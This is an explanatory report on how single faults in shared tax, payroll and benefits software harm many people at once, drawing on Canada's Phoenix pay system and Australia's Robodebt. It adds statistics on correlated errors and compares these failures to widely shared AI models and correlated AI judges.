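# What mass errors in tax, payroll and benefits software show about correlated AI failures

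## How one software error reaches many people

Governments and employers use software to work out what people owe or receive, such as income tax, wages and family benefits. One program may do this for a whole country. The operator is the body that uses the program to pay, tax or assess people, and the vendor is the company, if any, that supplies it. A shared system is a single piece of software, rule set or AI model that decides or calculates for many people. A mistake in a shared system can affect everyone whose case involves the faulty part. A correlated failure occurs when errors affect many people or systems together more often than they would by chance.

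Canada's Phoenix pay system and Australia's Robodebt scheme are two well-known cases. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021), a paper on a programming language for legal texts, mentions two more. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) programmed the rules for relief payments incorrectly, and nearly one million Americans received the wrong amount or nothing. In France, the military payroll system had to combine 174 bonuses and supplements. The state scrapped the system after three attempts to modernise it, but by then some military spouses had received a paycheck of 3 cents and others had learned, years late, that they owed the state huge sums.

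### From law to payment

Lawyers turn a legal rule into a written specification, which spells out the calculation in ordinary language, and programmers turn the specification into code. The code uses a person's data to calculate an amount, and the operator then sends that person a payment or a demand for payment.

Statutes are hard to turn into software because they tend to give the general case first and the exceptions later. Merigoux and colleagues use section 121 of the US tax code as their example. Its opening paragraph exempts the profit on the sale of a home if the seller owned it and lived in it for two of the previous five years. The next paragraph caps the exemption at $250,000. Later paragraphs raise the cap to $500,000 for some married couples and remove the exemption for anyone who used it on another sale within the past two years. A programmer who misses one of these later paragraphs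 will write a program that works for most sellers but fails for every seller in a particular situation.

Merigoux and colleagues found that in France, agency lawyers write the specification and programmers then code from it, "often never referring back to the original statute text". The specification is often ambiguous, so programmers spend hours on the phone with the lawyers. Lawyers also write the test cases that decide whether the program passes, and tight budgets limit the number and quality of these tests. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes a French program that calculates what each taxpayer owes under about 3,500 pages of tax code. The program has some 80,000 lines in a custom language from 1990, and only a handful of experts can audit it.

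American tax forms and their instructions fall between legal text and software. *Law And Order* (2026), a study of automatically translating these forms into programs, describes how an error in an early box carries into later boxes that depend on it. Checking only the final figure may therefore not show where the program departed from the rules. The same problem applies to any long calculation.

An invented benefit shows what can go wrong at each step. Suppose the law entitles a family to $100 a month for each child under 18, reduced by $10 for every $100 of monthly family income above $3,000. Single parents are exempt from the reduction. A couple with children aged 10 and 17 and a monthly income of $3,500 should receive $200 minus $50, or $150 a month.

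| Step | Invented error | Whom it reaches | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal rule | Lawyers wrongly count a child's own wages as family income | Couples above the income limit with a working child | $110 instead of $150 if the 17-year-old earns $400 |
| Specification | The document omits the exemption for single parents | Every single parent with an income above $3,000 | $150 instead of $200 for one with two children and $3,500 |
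| Code | The program tests for "under 17" | Every family with a 17-year-old that is due any benefit | $50 instead of $150 for the couple |
| Input data | An employer sends one month's pay file twice and the program adds the two together | Families of that employer's staff | Income appears as $7,000 and the couple receive nothing |
| Result | The program rounds down to a whole $100 | Every family whose amount is not a round hundred | $100 instead of $150 for the couple |
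| Payment | The program skips bank accounts whose number begins with zero | Every family with such an account | No payment |

Errors can also compound before they reach people. If the operator had paid the couple correctly for a year and then ran the faulty "under 17" program over those twelve months, the program would calculate an overpayment of $100 a month and the couple would get a demand for $1,200. Every other family that had a 17-year-old throughout the year and received any benefit would also get a demand, though the amount would vary. A couple with the same income and no other child would have received only $50 a month, so their demand would be for $600.

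The missing exemption in the table resembles a real error in the official online simulator for French family benefits. Merigoux and colleagues wrote their own program for the calculation, which rests on 27 articles of law. The calculation counts the dependent children, sets a base amount by income and location, adjusts for shared custody, and then applies special rules near the age and income limits. Their results matched the simulator's on a set of test cases. They found the error only when they read the simulator's source code. It lacked the rule that the income cap does not apply to one-child families in overseas territories, and the test cases had not included such a family.

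*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested how often programmers make this kind of error. Fifteen teams received the same excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code, and each built a tool to tell lay users how the law applies to them. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice and made the law stricter than it is, even when the team included a law student, and the participants did not recognise the errors. The teams were small, their members were students, and the excerpt mixed clear rules with vague ones, so the failure rate may be lower for professionals who program plain tax arithmetic. Programmers can also introduce rules that no law contains. The same paper cites a Colorado benefits system that asked applicants for food assistance whether they were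 "beggars", a word that appears in none of the legal texts.

### Scattered mistakes, common-cause failures and coincident failures

Clerks who work by hand make mistakes too. One misreads a child's age, another types 5,300 for 3,500, and two families with identical circumstances may get different amounts. These mistakes are scattered: each has its own cause, and a family that received too little has no particular reason to think that its neighbours did as well. (Clerks who follow the same faulty manual are another matter. The manual is then a shared rule set, and its mistakes spread much as a program's do.)

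In a common-cause failure, one fault in a shared system causes many errors. Every row of the table above is an example.

In a coincident failure, two or more separately built systems go wrong on the same case. The systems share no code that needs repair, but their errors may have a common cause, such as an ambiguous statute or a misunderstanding shared by their programmers. The fifteen bankruptcy tools partly fit this description, since separate teams tended to err toward harshness. Chance alone will produce a few coincidences. If two systems each give the wrong result to 1% of a million people, both will be wrong for about 100 people if their errors are independent, but for 10,000 if they fail on exactly the same people. In the latter case, the second system offers no protection. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI between the failure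 of a single widely adopted model and the connected failure of several.

### How correlation changes the number of people harmed

Suppose a system serves N people, and each has probability p of a wrong result in a given year. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two people. It is 0 if one person's error gives no information about another's, and 1 if the two always suffer an error together or not at all. The expected number of people harmed is Np, whatever the value of r. The variance, which measures how far the actual number tends to stray from the expected one, is

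Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The derivation starts with a variable for each person that equals 1 if the result is wrong and 0 otherwise. Each variable has variance p(1 − p), so the N variances add up to Np(1 − p). The variance of the sum also includes a covariance term for every ordered pair of different people. There are N(N − 1) such pairs, each contributing rp(1 − p), and adding the two parts gives the formula. *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* (2014) contains the same derivation for variables rescaled to a variance of 1. *Accounting for overdispersion and clustering in binomial data from N-of-1 trials* (John, Bang and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula in medicine, where repeated results from one patient tend to be similar.

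If each of a million people has a 1% chance of being harmed by an error, the expected number harmed is 10,000 whether the errors are independent or perfectly correlated, but the standard deviation is a thousand times larger when they are perfectly correlated.

| r | Expected number harmed | Standard deviation | An arrangement that produces this r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | about 99 | Each person's error arises separately |
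| 0.01 | 10,000 | about 9,950 | 100 groups of 10,000 people with the same circumstances; each group is wholly right or wholly wrong |
| 1 | 10,000 | about 99,500 | One fault strikes everyone or no one |

With no correlation, there are between 9,800 and 10,200 errors in nearly every year, and an operator can hire enough staff to correct them. With r at 1, ninety-nine years in a hundred have no errors, on average, and in the remaining one all million people get the wrong result. The middle row is closer to how tax and benefits software fails, because a fault usually affects people in one kind of situation. In that row, nobody is harmed in about 37% of years, while in about 8% of years the errors affect 30,000 people or more. A correlation of 0.01 is negligible between two individuals, but over a million people it makes the standard deviation a hundred times larger.

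The variance doesn't show who gets hurt, though. It is the same whether the errors affect a different group each year or single parents every year.

The same reasoning shows how much a second opinion is worth. Suppose N judges check a case, each with error probability p and with correlation r between the errors of any two. The variance of their average error is p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]/N. For n independent judges it would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

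n = N/[1 + (N − 1)r]

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges. At that correlation, ten judges carry as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones. Each added judge helps less, because the equivalent number of independent judges can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 4.8 here. Even a thousand such judges would carry less information than five independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to a 1965 work by Kish and notes that it assumes all pairs of judges have roughly equal correlations. Hossain and colleagues stress that the formula measures lost independent information and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

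The extreme case, r = 1, matters most for an operator. A tax engine is conventional software that calculates a return from fixed rules, so it gives the same output for the same input. When an auditor runs a return through the same engine again, r is 1 and the effective number of checks is still one, however many times the auditor repeats the run.

### What a shared system does better

None of this makes hand processing safer on average. Suppose clerks would get 3% of a million cases wrong each year, while the software would average 1%. Over a century, the clerks would make three million errors and the software one million, even if all the software's errors came in a single year. The case against the shared system therefore depends on whether the operator could find and repay a million people at once in that year, and whether those people could manage without the money in the meantime.

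Consistency is also an advantage of software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian government agencies, lists more consistent decisions, better quality and greater efficiency among the benefits of appropriately designed automated systems. A fault in one program also needs only one correction. When Merigoux and colleagues reported the missing rule for overseas families, the simulator's maintainers could repair it for every such family at once, whereas thirty thousand separate clerical errors would each have to be found. But the repair only corrects future results. People who have already received a wrong payment or demand still need a new calculation and their money back, which can take far longer than changing the code.

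In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that most objections to algorithmic monoculture, the use of a single algorithm for all decisions of one type, are weaker than they look. Critics often compare it to a country that plants a single crop and loses it all to one disease. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if all firms rank job applicants with the same algorithm, no more people are left without a job than if each firm had its own, because the number of jobs is fixed. This reply doesn't apply to taxes and benefits, where the number of correct payments isn't fixed and a single fault can make every payment wrong. They also argue that when outcomes depend on one algorithm, it may be easier to trace a bad pattern to its source and remove it, and this point applies better to taxes and benefits. They concede that many independent algorithms can pool more information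 than one equally accurate algorithm. An operator could in principle get both advantages by combining several algorithms into one system, but they doubt this is practical.

### Why AI models invite the comparison

A company trains an AI model once, and many people and firms then rely on its answers. A fault in the model can therefore become a common-cause failure, as a fault in a national payroll program can. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a tax engine, an AI model may answer the same question differently on two occasions.

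Different models can also fail together, because companies often train them on similar data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, work through a simple version. Suppose a rare group of qualified applicants makes up one person in a thousand, and several lenders train their models on the same random sample of a thousand people. The chance that the sample contains nobody from the group is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Every model may then reject the same qualified people, so applying to five lenders would help them no more than applying to one. A sample five times as large would cut the chance of missing the group to under 1%. Real models differ from one another in more ways than the models in this example, but Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that large language models pick the same wrong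 answer more often than chance would produce.

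## Canada's Phoenix pay system

Canada's federal government replaced its 40-year-old payroll system with Phoenix in 2016, and tens of thousands of public servants soon received too little pay, too much or none. Ten years later, Phoenix was still in use while the government was building a successor. The Auditor General of Canada, who audits the government on behalf of Parliament, has followed Phoenix throughout, mainly in three reports. *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) covers the errors after the launch, *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) covers the decisions that led to it, and *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) covers the remaining errors and the replacement.

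In 2009 Public Services and Procurement Canada, the federal pay department, began a project to move the pay work of 46 departments and agencies into a single Pay Centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The same project was also meant to replace the pay software of all 101 departments and agencies, which together employed 290,000 people. In June 2011 IBM won the contract to adapt PeopleSoft, a commercial payroll product. The project had a budget of C$310 million, half of it for the software, and the government expected it to save about C$70 million a year.

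Federal pay is unusually complicated. More than 105 collective agreements, along with other employment contracts, produce over 80,000 pay rules, and 34 separate personnel systems had to exchange data with Phoenix. The pay department added about 200 custom programs to PeopleSoft to cope with this.

### From a request to a paycheque

Suppose an employee fills in for her manager for six weeks. Federal employees who do this earn a higher rate for the period, known as acting pay. If her department uses the Pay Centre, the change goes through these steps:

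1. She or her manager sends a form and supporting documents to the Pay Centre by mail, email or fax.
2. Her department enters the change in its own personnel system, which sends the data to Phoenix.
3. A pay advisor at the Pay Centre works through the form and types further data into Phoenix.
4. Phoenix calculates her pay.
5. Her department reviews the amount and authorises the payment.
6. She receives her paycheque.

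Errors could start before a request reached the Pay Centre. Phoenix required departments to enter changes as they happened, but many departments habitually sent them afterwards. In early 2017 the pay department found that requests for new employees arrived, on average, 8 to 10 days after the employees started work. When a request is late, someone has to recalculate the employee's pay for earlier periods and pay the difference. At launch, Phoenix couldn't do this automatically for acting pay, so advisors did it by hand. About one in four outstanding requests concerned acting pay. Phoenix gained this function in March 2017, but there were so many possible acting arrangements that 40% of these requests still needed some manual work.

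In the third step, Phoenix often rejected what advisors had entered, and they often didn't know why, so they entered it again. After the launch, the pay department also discovered that entering certain kinds of data while Phoenix was calculating pay caused errors, so it locked advisors out of parts of the system for about five of every ten working days. The manual workaround for the lockout caused further errors.

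Phoenix could not automatically calculate pay for correctional officers, Coast Guard crews, nurses and a few other groups who work shifts under complex rules. These groups make up almost 10% of the federal public service, and their departments had to do much of the work outside Phoenix.

The department's review was the last chance to catch a mistake, but the restrictions on access often hindered it. Some departments learned at the last minute when the system would be open and had to check their payroll in the evening or at the weekend. Any error they missed joined the Pay Centre's queue as a new request.

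### The decisions before the launch

The project's managers knew about many of these weaknesses in advance. In the spring of 2012, IBM told the pay department that Phoenix would cost C$274 million to build and implement. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that acts as the government's employer and approves its spending, had allowed C$155 million. The Auditor General of Canada found that the pay department did not consider asking for more. The three executives in charge worked with IBM to shrink the project to fit the budget. They removed or deferred more than 100 pay functions, left others untested, assigned fewer staff, and cut the gap between the two launch waves from seven months to two. Retroactive acting pay was among the deferred functions. All 101 departments and agencies would start using Phoenix without the deferred functions, which the executives planned to add only after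 the last of them had moved.

The pay department had listed 984 functions that advisors needed at launch. The auditors reviewed 111 of them and found that 30 were not in Phoenix when it went live. Of the other 81, 20% had failed the department's own tests, and nobody retested them. So about 46 of the 111, or 41%, were missing or had failed their last test. If the 111 were typical, the same was true of about 400 of the 984. The department also never tested Phoenix as a whole system.

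A pilot running Phoenix in one department, while the old system still paid people, could have exposed these gaps. In June 2015 the executives cancelled the planned pilot because Phoenix was unstable and had major defects, and rescheduling would have delayed the launch. Eight months later they launched Phoenix in 34 departments and agencies.

The Treasury Board's secretariat hired the consulting firm Gartner to assess whether departments were ready. Gartner's report, delivered on 11 February 2016, thirteen days before the launch, recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay and running the old and new systems in parallel. In a parallel run, two separately built systems calculate the same payroll and staff look into every difference. The executives did not consider the recommendations before launching. Fourteen departments and agencies had also reported significant concerns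 in January. The pay department replied that Phoenix had more than 100 outstanding defects but that manual solutions were in place, which meant more work for the pay advisors.

The auditors called the project "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". One outside review concluded that Phoenix was ready, but the executives had approved the reviewers' questions and their list of interviewees, which contained only project staff. On 18 February the executives told the deputy minister, the department's most senior official, that everything was ready.

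The department finished its contingency plan less than two weeks before the launch. The plan mostly covered what to do if Phoenix stopped working, and it had no scenario in which Phoenix kept running but paid people the wrong amounts.

### The loss of the pay advisors

Before the change, the 46 departments and agencies had about 1,200 positions for pay advisors, who process pay, answer employees' questions and correct errors. The Pay Centre had 460. Under the old system advisors did much of the processing by hand, so someone had often looked at a change before it reached a paycheque. An advisor who handles prison officers' pay every fortnight is more likely to notice a missing shift premium than a newcomer in Miramichi who handles staff from several departments.

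The government expected Phoenix to make up for having fewer pay advisors. Advisors in the departments had each handled an average of 184 employees' files. The pay department expected each advisor to handle 200 after the move to Miramichi and at least 400 once Phoenix was running, enough for 460 advisors to cover 184,000 employees. By July 2015 it knew that they were handling about 150 each. Many experienced advisors had declined to move, and many of their replacements were new to the job. At 150 files each, covering 184,000 employees would take about 1,230 advisors, slightly more than the number of positions the government had eliminated. The executives did not hire more advisors or revise the expected savings, and they still transferred the second half of the files.

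The queue at the Pay Centre was therefore growing before Phoenix existed. These are the Auditor General of Canada's figures for the 46 departments and agencies:

| Date | Employees with an outstanding request | Outstanding requests |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2015 | 15,480 | 41,774 |
| 31 January 2016, just before the launch | 35,912 | 95,589 |
| 30 April 2016, just after the second wave | 72,182 | 206,223 |
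| 30 June 2017 | 152,517 | 494,534 |

Requests more than doubled in the last year of the old software. Some of that increase came from departments that were still handing over their files. After April 2016 the centre fell behind by about 20,000 requests a month.

The government eventually had to restore staff to pay work. By 2017, departments had hired, reassigned or planned to add close to 1,400 people to deal with pay problems. The pay department opened new pay offices around the country and gave staff in some departments direct access to Phoenix, which partly reversed the centralisation.

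### The first year and a half

The auditors calculated from a sample of employees that about 30% had a pay error (an overpayment, an underpayment or a delay) in early April 2016, and 51% a year later. Over the financial year, 62% of the sample received incorrect pay at least once. Part of the rise from 30% to 51% may come from more departments moving to Phoenix, because the second wave joined on 21 April 2016, after the first measurement.

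By June 2017 the government owed 51,000 underpaid employees C$228 million, an average of about C$4,500 each, and 59,000 overpaid employees owed it C$295 million, an average of about C$5,000 each. The errors totaled over C$520 million, with the two amounts added together because overpaying one employee does not compensate another who was underpaid. Nearly 49,000 employees had been waiting more than a year for the Pay Centre to process a request.

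A failure's detection lag is the time from the first wrong result until the operator acknowledges a systematic fault. Its repair time runs from then until the people affected have what they are due. For Phoenix, the detection lag was about four months. The pay department needed roughly another year to understand the problems better, and the repair time has not ended.

Because the gap between launch waves was shortened, every department was on Phoenix before the pay department recognised, around the end of June 2016, that it had a serious problem. The first 34 departments and agencies had moved on 24 February and the other 67 on 21 April. With the original seven-month gap, the second wave would have come in late September. The pay department had ignored many earlier warnings and might have gone ahead anyway, but it could have stopped with two thirds of the departments still on the old system.

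The pay department noticed the errors long before it understood them. At first it thought that many came from employees, managers and advisors who didn't know how or when to enter information. It did not acknowledge until January 2017 that the causes were more complex. It did not track pay errors, and told the auditors that the causes were too varied for this to be reasonable. It decided that it needed to analyse all 200 custom programs to find the errors that came from the software, but it began in March 2017 and had finished six by the end of June.

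The department's own figures also understated the queue. The auditors counted about 29% more outstanding requests, because the department left out possible duplicates and requests it thought had no financial effect. An advisor still had to open each of those requests to check. In July 2016 the department promised to clear the requests of 82,000 employees by the end of October. Eight months after that deadline, 5,000 of those employees were still waiting, and the total number of employees with outstanding requests had passed 150,000.

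### How much of the failure was in the code

Some of Phoenix's errors fit the simplest kind of common-cause failure, in which one flawed model of federal pay miscalculates everyone's wages. For example, a software fault caused errors when data was entered during a pay calculation, and it put every department that used Phoenix at risk. There were probably many other software faults, but only six of the 200 custom programs were examined, so nobody could say what share of the errors such faults caused.

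The description leaves out several causes, though. Managers had cut the missing functions to save money. Departments sent their data late, as they always had, and the system could not handle it. The advisors who might have dealt with both problems had lost their positions. Restoring the code did not fix these problems. After the acting-pay function was added in March 2017, outstanding requests kept rising, from about 464,000 at the end of that month to 495,000 at the end of June.

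One employee's pay depended on other employees' requests because the same few hundred advisors handled every request from the 46 departments and agencies. When acting-pay requests piled up, a new parent's leave request waited too, even if the form was perfect and Phoenix could calculate the result correctly. The parent's pay was then wrong because the change was late. Late changes take longer to process and mistakes create new requests, so delays led to more delays. Perfect code would have reduced the number of requests that needed an advisor, but the Pay Centre had too few advisors even before Phoenix.

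The Auditor General of Canada reports that 29% of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay in 2024–25. In the transactions the auditors checked, about two thirds of the errors came from data entry and about one third from delays in processing changes. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), a set of briefing notes for a parliamentary hearing, attributes about 70% of overpayments to late entry or processing.

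These figures don't rule out the software as a partial cause. The pay department also blamed users in 2016, and later had to admit that users were not the only cause. People make more entry errors when they have to apply complicated rules by hand, and the auditors note that Phoenix still needed manual workarounds for certain types of pay.

### The backlog after ten years

The backlog consists of pay transactions that the Pay Centre should already have processed. On 30 September 2025 it stood at 233,653 transactions affecting 133,619 employees, down from a peak of 447,080 transactions in the preceding two and a half years. About two thirds of the transactions were more than a year old, and 7%, or about 16,000, were more than six years old. The pay department had aimed to clear everything older than a year by March 2026. On 25 March 2026, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada,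 92,000 such transactions remained. The number had fallen by 6,000 in a month, and at that pace they would all be cleared in mid-2027.

The pay department's own monthly count showed about 186,000 late transactions on 24 September 2025, six days before the auditors' date. The auditors' figure is about a quarter higher because they included transactions and waiting time that the department excludes. The department counts only the time its advisors spend on a transaction. It leaves out the time they wait for another department to send a document and the time the centre spends checking its own work, although the employee is still waiting. By the department's method, late transactions had fallen to 132,000 by March 2026, so there has been progress whichever count is right.

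The department also puts the average accuracy of pay at 98.4% at the end of 2025, which may be compatible with errors for 29% of employees. If 98.4% is the share of individual paycheques that are correct, and errors are independent, the chance that all 26 of an employee's paycheques in a year are right is 0.984 to the power of 26, or about 66%. About 34% of employees would then have at least one error in a year.

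### Moving old errors into a new system

In May 2025 the government confirmed that Dayforce, another commercial product, would replace Phoenix and more than 30 personnel systems. The preliminary cost estimate is C$4.2 billion, excluding what departments and agencies will have to spend on their own transition. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission is due to switch first, followed by the pay department and Shared Services Canada, the government's IT agency, all in 2027–28. In January 2026 the pay department brought the completion date forward from 2034 to March 2031, partly to avoid the cost of running two systems for so long.

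The Auditor General of Canada concluded that officials were managing the project in a way that could deliver accurate pay and value for money, but warned that the shorter schedule leaves less time for testing and clearing the backlog. The government had also made little progress on simplifying the pay rules, which an independent review had named as a key lesson of Phoenix. The government and the unions agreed on some changes to retroactive pay in 2018, but by September 2025 they had not agreed on anything further. The pay department has therefore ordered add-ons to Dayforce for rules that will not change, such as those for acting and retroactive pay. The auditors counted three add-ons, and by May 2026 nine were planned. This is still a much simpler design than Phoenix, which has hundreds of customisations.

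The backlog matters for the replacement because the new system starts from the old system's records. For example, if nobody processed the form ending the arrangement for the employee who filled in for her manager, Phoenix would keep paying her an extra C$200 a fortnight, and would overpay her by C$10,400 over two years. If staff then copied her record into Dayforce, the higher rate would become her normal rate there. Dayforce would calculate each paycheque correctly but use the wrong rate, and it might use the same rate for her overtime and her next percentage raise. When an advisor reached the old form, the correction would have to cover pay from both systems.

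Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such an error, because the calculation is right. Even a parallel run would miss it, because Phoenix and Dayforce would calculate the same wrong amount from the same wrong record. To find the error, someone has to compare the record with the original documents.

In January 2016, departments reported that errors in data transferred from the old system into Phoenix put hundreds of employees at risk of wrong pay or no pay. For the later move to Dayforce, the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* describes pilot transfers in 2024–25 that used mock data. Mock data can reveal whether a transfer loses or alters records, but not whether the real records were already wrong.

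The pay department is trying to clear the backlogs of the first organisations before they move. Between April and September 2025, it cut Shared Services Canada's backlog by 61% and its own by 44%, compared with 21% for everyone else. The auditors found that it had not fully assessed how this would affect departments that move later, whose backlogs could grow larger and older in the meantime.

### Who paid

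The errors hurt employees first. Some went without wages, and others had to return money they had not realised was paid by mistake. The Ottawa Business Journal's *Federal civil servants to get up to 2500 each* reports that some suffered severe losses, including their homes.

Fifteen unions signed the Treasury Board of Canada's *Phoenix pay system damages agreement (2019)*, which compensated their members with extra days of leave. The Public Service Alliance of Canada (PSAC), the largest federal union, called the offer of five days "meagre" and held out for cash. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Phoenix pay system damages agreement (2020)* committed the government to "make whole" PSAC's members. According to Defence Stories' *Phoenix general compensation damages payments* (2021), written for military staff, they could receive up to C$2,500, with C$1,000 for 2016–17 and C$500 for each of the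 next three years. Up to C$1,000 of this was for the late implementation of earlier collective agreements, according to *Phoenix pay system*, a page by PIPSC, another large union, so at most C$1,500 was for Phoenix itself. The other unions' agreements entitled them to match whatever PSAC won, and their members received a catch-up payment in September 2021.

These general payments depended on which years an employee had worked, not on the size of Phoenix's errors. Employees with larger losses had to claim separately. PSAC's *FAQ* lists out-of-pocket expenses and additional losses alongside the general damages for stress and aggravation. PSAC's agreement covered damages only up to March 2020, although errors continued. After the government chose Dayforce, PIPSC's *Government moves forward with Dayforce* called for compensation for all Phoenix damage, whenever it occurred.

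Some employees without a union went to court. The 2020 agreement excludes members of *Bouchard*, a class action that the Quebec Superior Court had certified against the federal government. In April 2025 the same court approved a class-action settlement for non-unionised and casual staff, according to CP24's *Federal government moving ahead with new pay system to replace Phoenix* (2025). The approval came nine years after Phoenix launched and more than five years after most unions had settled.

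Meanwhile, the government was also trying to recover overpayments. In the autumn of 2021, the Pay Centre began sending letters to employees it believed had been overpaid since 2016. PIPSC says they had four weeks to respond, so an employee could have a month to check five-year-old pay records from a system known for its errors. The timing probably reflects a six-year legal limit on recovery, after which the government must write off overpayments. Some of the oldest transactions in the backlog may involve money it can no longer recover.

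It is harder to establish what IBM was answerable for, because the Auditor General of Canada's reports do not set out the liability terms of its contract. They do show that the pay department reduced what IBM had to deliver. The department and IBM agreed on the 2012 cuts, and in July 2013 the project's executives released IBM from customising the software for employees with disabilities. A client will struggle to hold a vendor responsible for work that the client removed from the contract. After the launch, the department hired IBM again as one of several firms that analysed the pay problems. The House of Commons' *PACP Committee Meeting* records that in 2026 the parliamentary committee on public accounts voted seven to none to ask for an independent inquiry into cost overruns on government IT contracts, including Phoenix.

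Taxpayers have paid by far the most. In 2012 the executives scaled back the project to avoid asking for another C$119 million. By 2017 the government expected to spend C$540 million over three years on pay problems. The auditors thought this was too low and pointed to Queensland Health's failed payroll system in Australia, which had cost over C$1.2 billion. In June 2025 a senior official put the cost of fixing Phoenix's problems at C$5.1 billion (Duggan, 2025, *Fixing Phoenix payroll problems cost Ottawa $5.1-billion, says federal official*), more than forty times what the executives had avoided asking for.

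The Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25* lists C$937.5 million in spending for that year. About C$166 million was for regular pay work that any system would need, which leaves roughly C$771 million for extra staff, repairs and related costs. Damages and the work on Dayforce are additional costs. In *Don't hide the cost of Phoenix*, PSAC objects to the Treasury Board's recommendation to stop reporting these costs publicly.

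## Australia's Robodebt scheme

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, using a calculation that the law did not allow. The scheme became known as Robodebt because it was largely automated. Its central calculation worked as officials had designed it, whereas many of Phoenix's errors arose because functions were missing or staff could not keep up.

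Two departments were responsible for Robodebt. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services handled welfare policy and law. The fullest account of what they did comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes.

The Australian government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation. The government recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The average debt was therefore about A$4,100, and those who paid lost just under A$2,000 each on average.

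Some of these people had been overpaid, and still owed money after the department recalculated their debts from better evidence. But the government had no legal basis for claiming any debt calculated from averaged income alone.

### From a tax record to a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Someone who works for half the year and then loses their job can claim benefits for the other half, however high their wage was. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink every fortnight. Their employers reported the same earnings to the tax office, but could give a single total for the whole financial year.

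The Royal Commission describes how Robodebt used the two sets of records:

1. Human Services obtained from the tax office the income that employers had reported for each recipient in a past year.
2. A program compared this income with what the recipient had reported to Centrelink and picked out the discrepancies.
3. Human Services wrote to the recipient, who had to go online and confirm or correct the employer's figure.
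4. If the recipient did not reply, confirmed the figure, or gave an explanation that the department rejected, the program spread the income evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given. This is income averaging.
5. The program worked out how much benefit the person should have received in each fortnight on the averaged income. Anything above that became a debt, and Human Services added a penalty of 10%.
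6. Human Services collected the debt by cutting the person's current benefit, arranging repayments, sending debt collectors or seizing tax refunds.

The request to confirm the figure in the fourth step was misleading. A recipient whose employer had reported the right annual total would naturally confirm it, with no warning in the letter that the program would then divide it by the number of fortnights.

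### How averaging created false debts

Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and lives on benefits for the next 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$13,000 that year. Suppose also, for illustration, that her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

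Averaging divides A$13,000 by 26 and shows an income of A$500 in every fortnight. The program therefore calculates that her benefit should have been lower by

0.5 × (A$500 − A$100) = A$200 a fortnight.

Over the 13 fortnights on benefit, this adds up to a debt of A$2,600, which the penalty raises to A$2,860, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income in the 13 fortnights when she worked, but this does not help her because she received no benefit then.

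The false debt grows as the job gets shorter, even if the annual income stays the same:

| Fortnights worked | Pay per fortnight | Fortnights on benefit | False debt before penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | A$500 | 0 | none |
| 20 | A$650 | 6 | A$1,200 |
| 13 | A$1,000 | 13 | A$2,600 |
| 5 | A$2,600 | 21 | A$4,200 |

If the warehouse worker's employer had reported the dates of her job, the program would have put A$1,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the rest, and she would have had no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Even correct dates would not have protected a casual worker whose pay varied from fortnight to fortnight within the same job.

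Averaging gives the right answer for a person on steady pay all year. The errors therefore fell on people with short or irregular jobs, who are also the most likely to need benefit for part of a year. The errors shared a single cause, which makes Robodebt a common-cause failure, but the size of each false debt depended on when the person had worked.

Deanna Amato's case shows how inaccurate the calculation could be. Centrelink claimed that she owed A$2,754 in student support from 2012 and sent its letters to an old address (Carney, 2019). She learned of the debt when the government seized her tax refund of A$1,709.87. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* reports that Centrelink had spread her income for the 2012 financial year over 26 fortnights. After she went to court, the government recalculated the debt as A$1.48, according to a news report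 in the AI Incident Database.

### The burden of proof

For years before Robodebt, Human Services compared tax and benefit records but treated a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate. Each year its officers reviewed about 20,000 files, chosen because the discrepancies were large and an overpayment was likely. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department had to find evidence of a debt before it could claim one. Officers used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that it matched their actual earnings.

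Robodebt reversed the burden of proof by treating the employer's total as correct unless the recipient disproved it. Recipients were less able to get evidence than the department, which had legal powers to obtain records from employers, whereas a former employee could only ask for them. Some employers had gone out of business or were unhelpful, and some recipients did not want a former boss to know that they had been on benefits. The demands went back as far as five years, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months.

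Many people never received the letter, because Human Services used the addresses in its old records. The letter gave no telephone number for the compliance division. Staff had deliberately left the number out so that people would reply online, because the planned savings depended on officials having few conversations with them.

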